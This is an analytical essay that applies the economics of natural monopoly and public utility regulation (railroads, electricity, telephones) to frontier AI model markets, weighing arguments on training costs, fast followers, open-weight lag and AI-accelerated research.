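# Natural monopoly and public utility regulation as precedents for frontier AI markets

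## What a natural monopoly is and how utilities were regulated

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. American economists developed the idea in the late nineteenth century to explain why railroads, telegraphs and gasworks repeatedly came under the control of a single company. For most of the twentieth century it was the usual economic argument for public utility regulation, under which a government allows one supplier and a commission controls its prices. Legal scholars and economists now use the economics of these older industries to debate whether the argument also applies to foundation models, the AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, such as chatbots and coding agents. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) compares some machine-learning applications with railways,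 electric grids and telephone networks, while *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the AI industry does not fit the description.

### The cost test

The modern test is a property of costs called subadditivity. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q in one firm, and let two firms split that quantity into Q1 and Q2. Cost is subadditive if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

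for every way of dividing the output, among two firms or more. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, adds that the inequality has to hold over the whole range of quantities that buyers might demand.

If a railroad track between two towns costs 100 a year whatever the traffic, and each ton carried adds 1, one railroad carrying 50 tons spends 150, or 3 a ton. Two railroads with their own tracks, carrying 25 tons each, spend 125 apiece, for a total of 250, or 5 a ton. The extra 100 pays for an unneeded second track.

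Suppose both tracks exist and the owners compete. A price of 5 would cover both owners' costs, but once the tracks are built, each owner gains from carrying any ton at a price above 1. If one line cuts its price to 4.90 and takes all the traffic, it collects 245 against costs of 150, while its rival carries nothing and still owes 100. So the rival cuts its price too. The undercutting has no obvious stopping point above 1, and at 1 each line takes in 25 and spends 125. Both lose their entire fixed cost every year until one fails or they stop competing. Roughly this happened in the nineteenth century. McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* recounts that American and British governments often chartered duplicate railroads so that they would compete, and the price wars ended in bankruptcies, mergers and cartels.

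The survivor breaks even at 3 a ton. If shippers would pay up to 8 rather than let their grain rot, it can charge 8 and make a profit of 250 a year. In practice, some customers stop buying as the price rises, and the value they lose goes to no one. *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation* (Posner 1999, a reissue of a 1969 article) gives the example of a monopolist that makes widgets for 4 cents each and maximizes its profit by selling 10,000 of them at 7 cents. The $300 profit is a transfer from buyers to the owner. Another $50 of value is lost because 3,000 other buyers go without widgets, though they would have paid 5 or 6 cents, more than the widgets cost to make.

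Whether a newcomer will undercut the price of 8 depends on whether the fixed cost is also sunk, meaning that the investor cannot recover it on leaving. The economists Baumol, Panzar and Willig showed in 1982 that if entrants could come and go without losing their investment, the threat of entry would hold a lone railroad's price to 3 a ton without regulation. But newcomers stay out because an embankment has little resale value and they know the incumbent can drop its price to 1 on the day a new line opens. Joskow notes that sunk capital made up a large share of costs in most of the industries regulated as natural monopolies.

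The railroad example also assumes that shippers see the two lines as interchangeable. McNish writes that by the 1910s and 1920s, economists had noticed that almost every factory has high fixed costs, so by the same reasoning most of modern industry would need a utility commission. In the 1930s, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson explained how competing firms can cover their fixed costs when their products differ. Someone who prefers one brand of cola will not switch to save a penny, so each maker can charge more than marginal cost and pay for its bottling plant. Two sets of plants may still cost more than one. High fixed costs can therefore make a single firm the cheapest arrangement without making competition ruinous, and arguments about natural monopoly often conflate these two effects.

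People also confuse subadditivity with related ideas such as economies of scale, meaning an average cost that falls as output grows. Economies of scale guarantee subadditive cost for a firm with one product, but cost can be subadditive without them. Joskow uses the cost function C = 1 + q², where average cost falls until output reaches 1 and rises afterwards. At a total output of 1.2, one firm spends 2.44 and two equal firms spend 2.72, so one firm is still cheaper even though its average cost is rising. At an output of 2, one firm spends 5 and two spend 4. Growth in demand can therefore end a natural monopoly even if technology doesn't change.

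A multi-product natural monopoly needs economies of scale and also economies of scope, which means that making the goods together costs less than making them apart. Joskow borrows from the economist William Sharkey a cost function, C = q1 + q2 + (q1q2)^(1/3), under which a bigger firm has lower average costs for any fixed mix of the two goods. But one firm making 8 units of each good spends 20, while two firms that each make 8 units of one good spend 16 in total.

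Network effects mostly affect demand. A social network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so everyone may end up on one service, whatever it costs to run. Goldstein and Salib treat this as a separate route to market power, but not a certain one, since TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist alongside Facebook.

The number of firms in a market does not show whether it is a natural monopoly. Under Posner's definition, three firms can share a natural monopoly, though they will waste money until two of them fail or merge. A market that could support five firms may have only one because that firm holds a patent. The distinction matters in law because, as Joskow points out, American antitrust law does not forbid having a monopoly. A firm that wins only because its costs are lower has not broken antitrust law, and breaking it up would raise costs.

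### The regulatory bargain

Legislatures responded with a set of controls that depend on one another. A new supplier needs a licence, and the commission refuses one to the second railroad because doing so saves 100 a year. Since the farmer then has no other railroad to use, the licensed firm accepts a duty to serve everyone in its territory who pays the posted price, and it needs permission to abandon a line. The duty would mean little if the firm could quote one miller 3 and his competitor 9, so the firm files a public schedule of prices, called a tariff, and may not discriminate unduly between customers. The commission does accept price differences that reflect differences in cost. In Joskow's example, a factory that takes electricity at high voltage can pay less because it does not use the low-voltage wires that homes need.

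Price control is the last piece, and the hardest to run. The commission wants a price near 3, but the firm knows its costs far better than the commission does. The firm also has constitutional rights: the government may not take its property without compensation, so prices must give it a reasonable chance to recover what it prudently invested. American commissions settled on rate-of-return regulation, which in simplified form is

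revenue = operating cost + (capital base × allowed return)

Suppose an electricity company spends 40 million dollars a year on fuel, wages and depreciation. Its plant and wires have a book value of 200 million dollars, and the commission allows an 8% return on that value. The company may then collect 40 + (200 × 0.08) = 56 million dollars a year. If it expects to sell 560 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Joskow's fuller formula has separate terms for depreciation and taxes. In a hearing called a rate case, the commission excludes spending it finds unreasonable (his example is baseball tickets for the chief executive's family), then divides the remaining total among classes of customers.

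The formula allows a profit only on capital. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed how this affects a firm whose allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. Suppose the electricity company can raise money at 6% and is allowed to earn 8%. It can do a job by hiring a crew for 10 million a year or by installing 200 million of equipment, which costs 12 million a year to finance (leaving depreciation aside). An unregulated firm would hire the crew. The regulated firm would only recover the crew's wages, but it can charge customers 16 million a year for the equipment. It therefore installs the equipment and earns 4 million, while customers pay 16 million for a job the crew could have done for 10 million. Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to the telephone and telegraph industry, also found that such a firm has a reason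 to expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, and may push rivals out of them.

It is less clear how much of this happened. Joskow reports that empirical tests of the model "have not been particularly successful". The model assumes a regulator who knows almost nothing and lets prices follow costs immediately. In practice, prices stay fixed between rate cases, sometimes for years, and the firm keeps whatever it saves in the meantime. The waste that researchers did find came mostly from managers not trying very hard to keep costs down. Many regulators later turned to price caps, which fix the price in advance and let the firm keep its savings. But a commission unsure of the true costs has to set the cap high enough for a high-cost firm to survive, so a low-cost firm keeps the difference.

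### Grain, railroads, electricity, telephones

The legal basis for utility regulation came from a case about grain storage. In 1871 Illinois capped what Chicago's grain elevators could charge, and opponents argued that the cap deprived owners of property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. According to the reference article *Munn vs Illinois*, the vote was seven to two, and Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on an old common-law doctrine that let governments regulate property "affected with a public interest". Joskow counts the elevators' near-monopoly among the important factors in the decision. Until the 1930s the Court applied the doctrine narrowly, and in practice a business usually had to be both a necessity and a monopoly to fall under it.

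Several states set up railroad commissions in the 1870s. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a federal one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was the first federal agency for economic regulation. Its power over rates was weak at first but grew substantially in the first two decades of the twentieth century.

Cities were the first to regulate electricity, because a company needed a city's permission to string wires along its streets. This permission, called a franchise, was a contract that the city could not easily change without the company's consent. A history in the Cato Review of Business & Government dates the period of municipal franchises from 1879 to 1907. Troesken's *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* found that Massachusetts was the only state to regulate utilities other than railroads in the nineteenth century, and that its powers were limited.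 In 1907, Wisconsin and New York created strong commissions. Wisconsin's could refuse entry, fix rates, and control new capacity and the sale of securities, and other states copied it.

The regulated monopoly in telephones was AT&T's Bell System, which owned local lines, long-distance lines and equipment. Regulators pursued social as well as economic goals by keeping local rates low and long-distance rates high, which Joskow calls the opposite of what the theory of efficient pricing suggests, and by keeping rural service cheap relative to its cost. High long-distance prices attracted competitors that carried only long-distance calls. AT&T resisted them for more than a decade, then settled with the Department of Justice in 1982 and spun off its local networks into seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier. The break-up was based on the view that only the local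 wires were a natural monopoly. Long-distance prices fell substantially afterwards, although the economist Robert Crandall, whom McNish cites, thinks an interconnection rule could have achieved much the same without a break-up.

### Economists' doubts

By the time of the settlement, many economists had lost faith in this form of regulation. Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that even if a market has room for only one firm, firms can still compete to be that firm. The city could auction the franchise to whichever firm offers customers the lowest price. With enough bidders in the railroad example, the offers fall towards 3 a ton, and the city never has to audit any firm's books. Joskow's main reservations are that the auction needs enough bidders acting independently, and that firms differ in what they know and own, so the winning price may stay well above cost. Another difficulty is that American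 cities had already tried governing electricity companies by franchise, and the states moved to commissions afterwards. Demsetz's scheme was stricter than most of those franchises, but a contract signed today would still have to suit the costs and technology of decades later.

Posner went further, accepting that some markets are natural monopolies but denying that this justifies regulating them. In his view, the benefits of utility regulation "cannot be shown to outweigh its costs", and governments might do better to leave even an efficient monopolist alone, subject to antitrust law. As McNish summarises it, part of his case is that the realistic alternative to monopoly is usually a few large firms that also charge fairly high prices, and that entrepreneurs look for ways around any monopolist who overcharges. Posner thought ending the regulation of natural monopolies was politically hopeless,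 so he also proposed the milder step of deregulating industries that were never natural monopolies, such as trucking, aviation and natural gas production.

Congress largely took the milder advice, with good results. McNish cites a federal estimate that air fares fell 40% between 1980 and 2006. We can infer little from this about Posner's stronger claim, because several airlines can serve the same market, and governments have seldom let a local electricity or water network charge what it likes. Williamson (1976) thought economists' general contempt for regulation was undeserved and too sweeping, and wanted them to work out which activities need some form of regulation and which don't.

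### Trucks, mobile phones and slow regulators

Whether a service is a natural monopoly depends on the technology available. Once trucks could carry freight between the two towns, the shipper had an alternative that required no second track, and the railroad's low cost per ton no longer gave it the power to charge 8. Congress kept regulating the railroads and in 1935 put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission as well, although Joskow says trucking clearly lacked the characteristics of a natural monopoly. According to McNish, most observers agreed by the 1970s that railroads were no longer natural monopolies, but substantial deregulation followed only around 1980. In 1980 Nina Cornell, a senior official at the Federal Communications Commission, complained that others were calling to extend utility regulation to oil and cable television even as Congress was deregulating some industries.

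The same pattern appeared in telephones. Mobile phones reach customers by radio, bypassing the local wires that the 1982 settlement had treated as the monopoly. Yet the Telecommunications Act of 1996 set off years of dispute over what local companies could charge competitors to use those wires, and McNish finds few practical benefits.

Part of the delay comes from accounting. A commission that spreads the cost of a telephone switch over decades keeps each year's bill low, but if a better switch arrives halfway through, customers still owe the other half. Ending the monopoly at that point means deciding who bears the loss, and Joskow describes how such "stranded" costs caused problems during the move to competition in telephones and electric power. In 2007, however, he still considered important parts of the electricity, gas, water and telecommunications networks to be natural monopolies.

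### Training and answering

A foundation model has a cost structure broadly similar to a railroad's. The developer must first train the model, much as a railroad must first lay track. Training means running very large numbers of specialised chips over text, images and practice problems until the model's internal parameters are good enough. This cost is largely fixed, whether the finished model answers a thousand questions or a trillion. Each answer, like each extra ton of freight, then adds a marginal cost, mainly for chip time and electricity, which Goldstein and Salib describe as low compared with the cost of training.

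## The case that foundation models tend towards natural monopoly

Scholars in several fields already suspected that machine learning favours monopoly when Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, developed the idea in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. He argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, and that the likeliest are those that are expensive to develop, need a lot of computing to optimize, and have strong network effects.

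A high development cost favours the company with the most customers. Suppose a company spends $10 million building a system and a tenth of a cent answering each query. If it answers a million queries, each one costs about $10 on average. At a billion queries, the average falls to about a cent, and a newcomer with a million queries can't come near that price. Data also creates network effects. Users leave a record of what they asked and which answers they liked, which a rival with the same computers would lack. The company trains on that record, and better answers bring in more users.

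These effects need not be equally strong for a foundation model, which does many jobs at once.

### One model for many trades

Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the argument to the models behind chatbots in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Writing a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the clear leader, they concluded that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly".

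The case rests mainly on economies of scale and scope. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more. Adapting the finished model to one customer's needs (fine-tuning) costs far less, and the customer often supplies the data. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a company that wanted to sell only holiday planning would have to train a similar model and recover the cost from one product. In a footnote, Vipra and Korinek draw the textbook conclusion that a single producer would be efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. They add that this would give the producer a lot of market power.

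They thought network effects were fairly minor. Conversations with users provide training data, but someone who uses a chatbot gains little from strangers using it too. So network effects already looked like a weaker condition for foundation models than the others on Narechania's list.

Vipra and Korinek gave more weight to the advantage of being first and to scarce inputs. Large technology companies hold most of the data that people generate online. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Engineers who can build a frontier model take years to train, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. The leaders had also stopped publishing their methods, and OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4.

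I would separate these barriers from the cost argument, though Vipra and Korinek count both as forces towards natural monopoly. A shortage of engineers limits the number of competitors while it lasts, but it doesn't mean that one firm can supply the market at a lower cost than two.

Their forecast was also narrower than the phrase "natural monopoly" suggests. They expected one or a few firms at the frontier and intense competition among less advanced models. Even at the frontier, they thought the computing costs of 2023 were too low to keep entrants out for long, and that the serious barrier would come with larger models.

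### Sixteen labs past GPT-4

Entrants arrived quickly. In a draft from March 2024, Korinek and Vipra (2024) still called the market concentrated, largely because of fixed costs. By that November, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model would beat second-placed Google's about 55% of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58%. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

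None of this refutes the natural monopoly argument, because the two railroads in the earlier example also charged prices near running cost before one of them failed. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pattern among online platforms in the early 2000s, where a first mover attracted many rivals, everyone lost money for years, and a shake-out left one or a few companies earning monopoly profits. They saw early signs of the same pattern in AI in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with two other startups.

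Prices kept falling after that. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) cites an OECD index in which the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A monopolist taking monopoly profits would not usually cut prices so fast, but cheaper computing could explain much of the drop, and the index can't separate its effect from that of lower profit margins. The cost of completing a task may also fall more slowly than the price of text, because AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more text per task.

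Korinek and Vipra kept one claim from the 2023 argument, about how many firms can survive. Spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. If that growth continues, they write, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let S be what customers pay all developers in a year beyond the cost of running the models, and let F be what each developer must spend to stay at the frontier. The market then has room for at most S/F developers. If S is $12 billion and F is $2 billion, six can survive. Now let F triple each year while S only doubles:

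| Year | S ($ billion) | F ($ billion) | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 6 firms |
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 4 firms |
| 2 | 48 | 18 | 2 firms |
| 3 | 96 | 54 | 1 firm |

If S triples as well, there is room for six indefinitely. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster, and I don't see how the cost structure alone could settle it. The table also overstates the smaller firms' prospects, because S would shrink if several of them sold close substitutes and undercut each other.

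*Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a later handout based on an interview with Narechania, describes rising development costs as pushing the industry towards either a natural monopoly or a "natural oligopoly", in which the market has room for a few firms.

### How costly is a second model?

The cost test measures how much society would save by having only one developer, which is a separate question from how many developers survive. The saving depends on how large the cost of training is relative to the cost of answering queries.

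For GPT-4, the added cost of duplicate training may have been small. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj cite an informal analysis suggesting that running ChatGPT might cost more every week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. If the two costs were equal, one firm would spend 1 unit on training and 52 on answering over a year, for a total of 53. Two firms that each trained a GPT-4 and split the customers would spend 54. One firm is still cheaper, so the cost is subadditive, but the duplication adds less than 2%, whereas the second track in the railroad example added two thirds.

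That estimate is rough and several years old, and it probably makes having two firms look less wasteful than it is. Published training costs usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. A developer that has to train a new and more expensive model every few months also pays the fixed cost repeatedly. On the other side, growing use raises the total cost of answering queries, and heavy use by agents raises it further. My guess is that duplication wastes a much smaller share of total spending for foundation models than it did for railroads, but someone with access to the labs' accounts could easily prove me wrong.

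The comparison also assumes that the two models are interchangeable. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the research institute RAND, includes product homogeneity among its criteria, along with economies of scale and scope, sunk costs and network effects. This matters because a second training run adds only competition if both models do the same things equally well, whereas customers get something more for the extra money if one is better at programming and the other at medical questions. The 2024 leaderboard scores make the leading models look like close substitutes, which is how Korinek and Vipra read them, but models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on particular tasks.

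It is harder to tell how much of a lab's spending is sunk than it was for an embankment. A lab that quits can sell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on electricity and researchers' time for a training run. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. That fits what happened in 2024, but the spending required was growing about threefold a year.

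### Models that speed up the next model

Korinek and Vipra also describe a force towards monopoly that railroads and electricity companies never had. Foundation models can do some of the work of building foundation models, especially the programming. A lab with better internal models than its competitors should therefore make faster progress on the next version, which will be even more useful for this work. As long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows. They call this an "intelligence feedback loop", and in the extreme case, where a model improves itself without human help, they expect it to create a large monopoly.

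In 2024 their evidence was thin. They pointed to the fast pace of AI progress and to Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Much better evidence appeared in November 2026, when METR, an AI evaluation group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

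They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for this main estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

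The first half of the loop, in which better models speed up research, now has fairly good support, at least for tasks with clear answers. The second half, in which the leader's advantage grows, does not follow from it, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If every leading lab doubled its speed over the same period, METR could have found the same figure with no lab gaining on another.

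METR also ran the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4 times the earlier rate. I would put little weight on the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 as evidence that Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals, because the two explanations METR offers, as Bot Mutiny reports them, are both about how well the scores track real ability. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

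A more basic difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Suppose two labs climb the same ladder, each at a speed that depends only on the rung it has reached, and one starts six months late. The follower reaches every rung six months after the leader, because at each rung its models are exactly as helpful as the leader's were. The lead in time stays at six months however strong the feedback is, but the lead in capability grows. When both labs climb one rung a month, the leader is six rungs ahead, and once both climb two a month, it is twelve ahead.

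The leader needs some further advantage to stretch its six-month lead into a year. It could, for example, use its larger revenue to buy more chips than the follower will have at the same stage. The follower may also have advantages, since it can hire the leader's engineers, study its products and rent its released models. But even a constant delay could favour monopoly, because customers choose between the models on sale today and may value a gap of twelve rungs much more than a gap of six.

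Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, some of its advantage lies in knowledge that rivals could use, and how long that advantage lasts depends partly on how long the company can keep the knowledge to itself.

### Chips, customers and other complements

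Azoulay and colleagues think labs can't keep their advances to themselves for long, but still expect the market to become concentrated. They use David Teece's 1986 framework for explaining why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. In that framework, an inventor's profit depends partly on whether the inventor can stop others from copying the idea, and partly on who controls the "complementary assets", the other things a company needs in order to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and a trusted brand.

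Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence on copying is the leak of Llama, a language model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, began offering to researchers in early 2023. About a week later, someone posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on the forum 4chan. Startups and university groups immediately began building on it. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that such groups had introduced by the end of the year descended from Llama. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a free and fairly good model was evidently not enough to take the market from them.

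The paper lists six assets that could explain why: the computing environment, the capacity to serve a model to millions of users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the data that users generate. Computing is the most obvious. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth around $10 billion at retail prices. Distribution may matter as much, though the paper treats it as part of serving. A company that owns a web browser or a messaging app can make its own model the default and improve the answers with a user's location or browsing history. Safety procedures could also favor established firms if governments make them compulsory, because those firms will already have paid for them. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to Europe's data protection law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

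I find benchmarks the least convincing item, since outsiders can run the public ones. On user data, the paper itself says it is too early to tell whether human feedback will favour the firms that collect the most of it.

The outcome they predict resembles the smartphone industry, with a few large companies controlling the foundation models and newcomers confined to building applications on top. This differs from natural monopoly, because three technology giants could keep everyone else out even if one firm had no cost advantage over three. Setting prices as if for a railroad would then address the wrong problem. On this view, much of the power also lies outside the model market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, at a time when they considered competition among the labs buying those chips fierce. *An Antimonopoly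 Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also finds concentration at several layers of the AI stack and attributes it to the structure of the technology.

Azoulay and colleagues offer their prediction with "many caveats". Cheaper training methods could reduce the value of owning a huge computing system. The assets that turn out to matter may not exist yet, in which case the eventual oligopolists could be companies not yet founded. Or one large company might decide that it gains more by giving its models away than by selling them, as Meta then seemed to be doing, and so keep the others from closing the market. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still found meaningful concentration among model developers and their infrastructure suppliers in May 2026, and warned that vertical integration and circular financing deals could make it worse. It also found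 significant uncertainty about how the model market would evolve, including how demand would divide between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

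## The case that foundation models are not a natural monopoly

In a 2026 essay, Goldstein and Salib thought that two changes had made earlier research on concentration in AI outdated. First, since late 2024, labs had been improving their models mainly through practice on hard problems rather than by training them on ever more text. Second, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a free model that came close to OpenAI's best and reportedly cost just over $5 million to train. Goldstein and Salib accept that fixed costs are high and marginal costs low, but deny that this creates a natural monopoly, because training costs little compared with demand, rivals can catch up cheaply, user data matters little, and the products differ.

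Early leads in this industry have not lasted. In 2017 Google looked like the future monopolist, since it had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money and computing power than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, partly with money from other large technology companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's newest model was still three points behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

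### Training costs against demand

Goldstein and Salib argue that a fixed cost excludes competitors only if it is large relative to demand. They put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT's 900 million users at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, one firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion, about 17% more. Cost is still subadditive, so their argument amounts to a claim that the waste from training a second model is small.

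The 17% is simply training's share of one firm's total cost. If F is the fixed cost and V is the cost of answering everyone's queries, each extra firm adds F/(F + V). The answer therefore depends heavily on F and on the number of firms:

| Fixed cost per firm | One firm spends | Two firms spend | Four firms spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion (17% more) | $9 billion (50% more) |
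| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion (67% more) | $45 billion (200% more) |

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier, so even their figures imply 50% more spending than one firm would need. At a fixed cost of $10 billion, a second lab is as wasteful as the second railroad track was.

If F means only the final training run, the low figure looks about right or even too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this count includes the later practice stage, though a reply to it says the largest models may have used more. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about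 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

But the final training run is only part of what a lab spends to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier labs' losses mainly to investment in research and growth, and do not take them as evidence that earlier models were unprofitable. For the cost test, however, research belongs in the fixed cost F whenever a second lab has to repeat it.

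Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion at a yearly rate. That figure is the sum of its revenue, which MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts at $16.95 billion, up 1,127% from a year before, and its operating loss, which Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts at $567 million. The quarter's revenue was more than OpenAI expected for all of 2025. A second lab that repeated Anthropic's model development would add nearly $12 billion a year in costs if development made up a sixth of Anthropic's operating costs, and $35 billion if it made up half.

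The same accounts support Goldstein and Salib's separate claim that competition is not ruinous. In the railroad price war, each line lost its entire fixed cost every year. Despite several strong rivals, Anthropic came within about 3% of covering all its operating costs, including research on future models.

The accounts also bear on Korinek and Vipra's question of whether revenue or fixed costs will grow faster. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, while its computing spending grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That comparison suggests the market was becoming able to support more labs. But Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 47% over the previous quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year when compounded, which is barely faster than the growth in spending. The comparison is only a rough guide to the whole market, because some of Anthropic's revenue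 may have come at the expense of rivals and computing spending includes answering users' queries as well as research.

Goldstein and Salib offer another reason high fixed costs might not produce a monopoly. Once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This reasoning applies to data centres but not to training, because a lab can copy a trained model's weights to any number of data centres and never has to train the model again to serve more customers.

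### Near the frontier at a discount

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that staying just behind the frontier costs a company much less than leading, partly because labs keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, and ask what would have happened to the railroads if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Within a few years, a competitor could have built a second line for a small fraction of the first one's cost. The second line would still have been wasteful, but the waste would have shrunk as costs fell.

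At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $600 million in six months and $125 million in two years. The research group Epoch AI thinks progress may be faster, with the computing needed for a given capability falling severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. If it fell tenfold a year, the model would cost about $320 million after six months.

Cheaper training doesn't make it cheaper to reach the frontier, because the leading developers use the same improvements to build better models. If spending on frontier models triples each year, as it roughly did until 2024, a frontier model that costs $1 billion today will be succeeded in two years by one that costs $9 billion, while matching today's model will cost $125 million. Whether the cheaper model is a real competitor depends on how much more customers will pay for the better one.

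They also argue that this difference is small, because performance follows a power law in computing, so each further gain takes a much larger increase in spending. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is roughly proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. By that estimate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing would have a loss only about 12% higher.

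The argument is weakest where it infers commercial value from loss. Kaplan explains that loss describes a model before it learns through practice to write code or solve scientific problems. A model that is slightly worse at predicting text could be much worse at programming, and a company that needs a working program may pay little for one that nearly works.

Even so, actual models suggest that following a leading developer is very cheap. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's database, it scores 148 on the Capabilities Index against GPT-5's 150, and its estimated training compute is about one eleventh of GPT-5's. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, and the ranges around the two scores overlap.

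That saving is larger than the general trend in efficiency would produce in six months. GPT-5 may have been inefficient for its score, or Moonshot may have tuned its model more closely to benchmarks. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. If much of the saving comes from distillation, the follower's low cost depends on another company continuing to pay to develop frontier models. In that case, customers still gain a cheaper supplier, but the follower's $5 million or $10 million is no longer a good estimate of the cost of entering the market independently.

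DeepSeek's $5 million training figure has a similar problem, because it leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published training costs also leave out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same sum. Both replies are fair, but the second applies only to a company willing to sell a model that is behind the frontier.

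### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

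Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its index. Mantell and Stewart report a longer delay in cybersecurity, six to seven months, but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

DeepSeek V3, the $5 million model that Goldstein and Salib rely on, was a slower follower than these. It overtook GPT-4 about 21 months after that model's release, though they put the gap at just a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 almost ten months behind the closed models of its day, the widest gap on its chart. The gap has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months, so the 2026 evidence supports Goldstein and Salib's argument better than their own example does.

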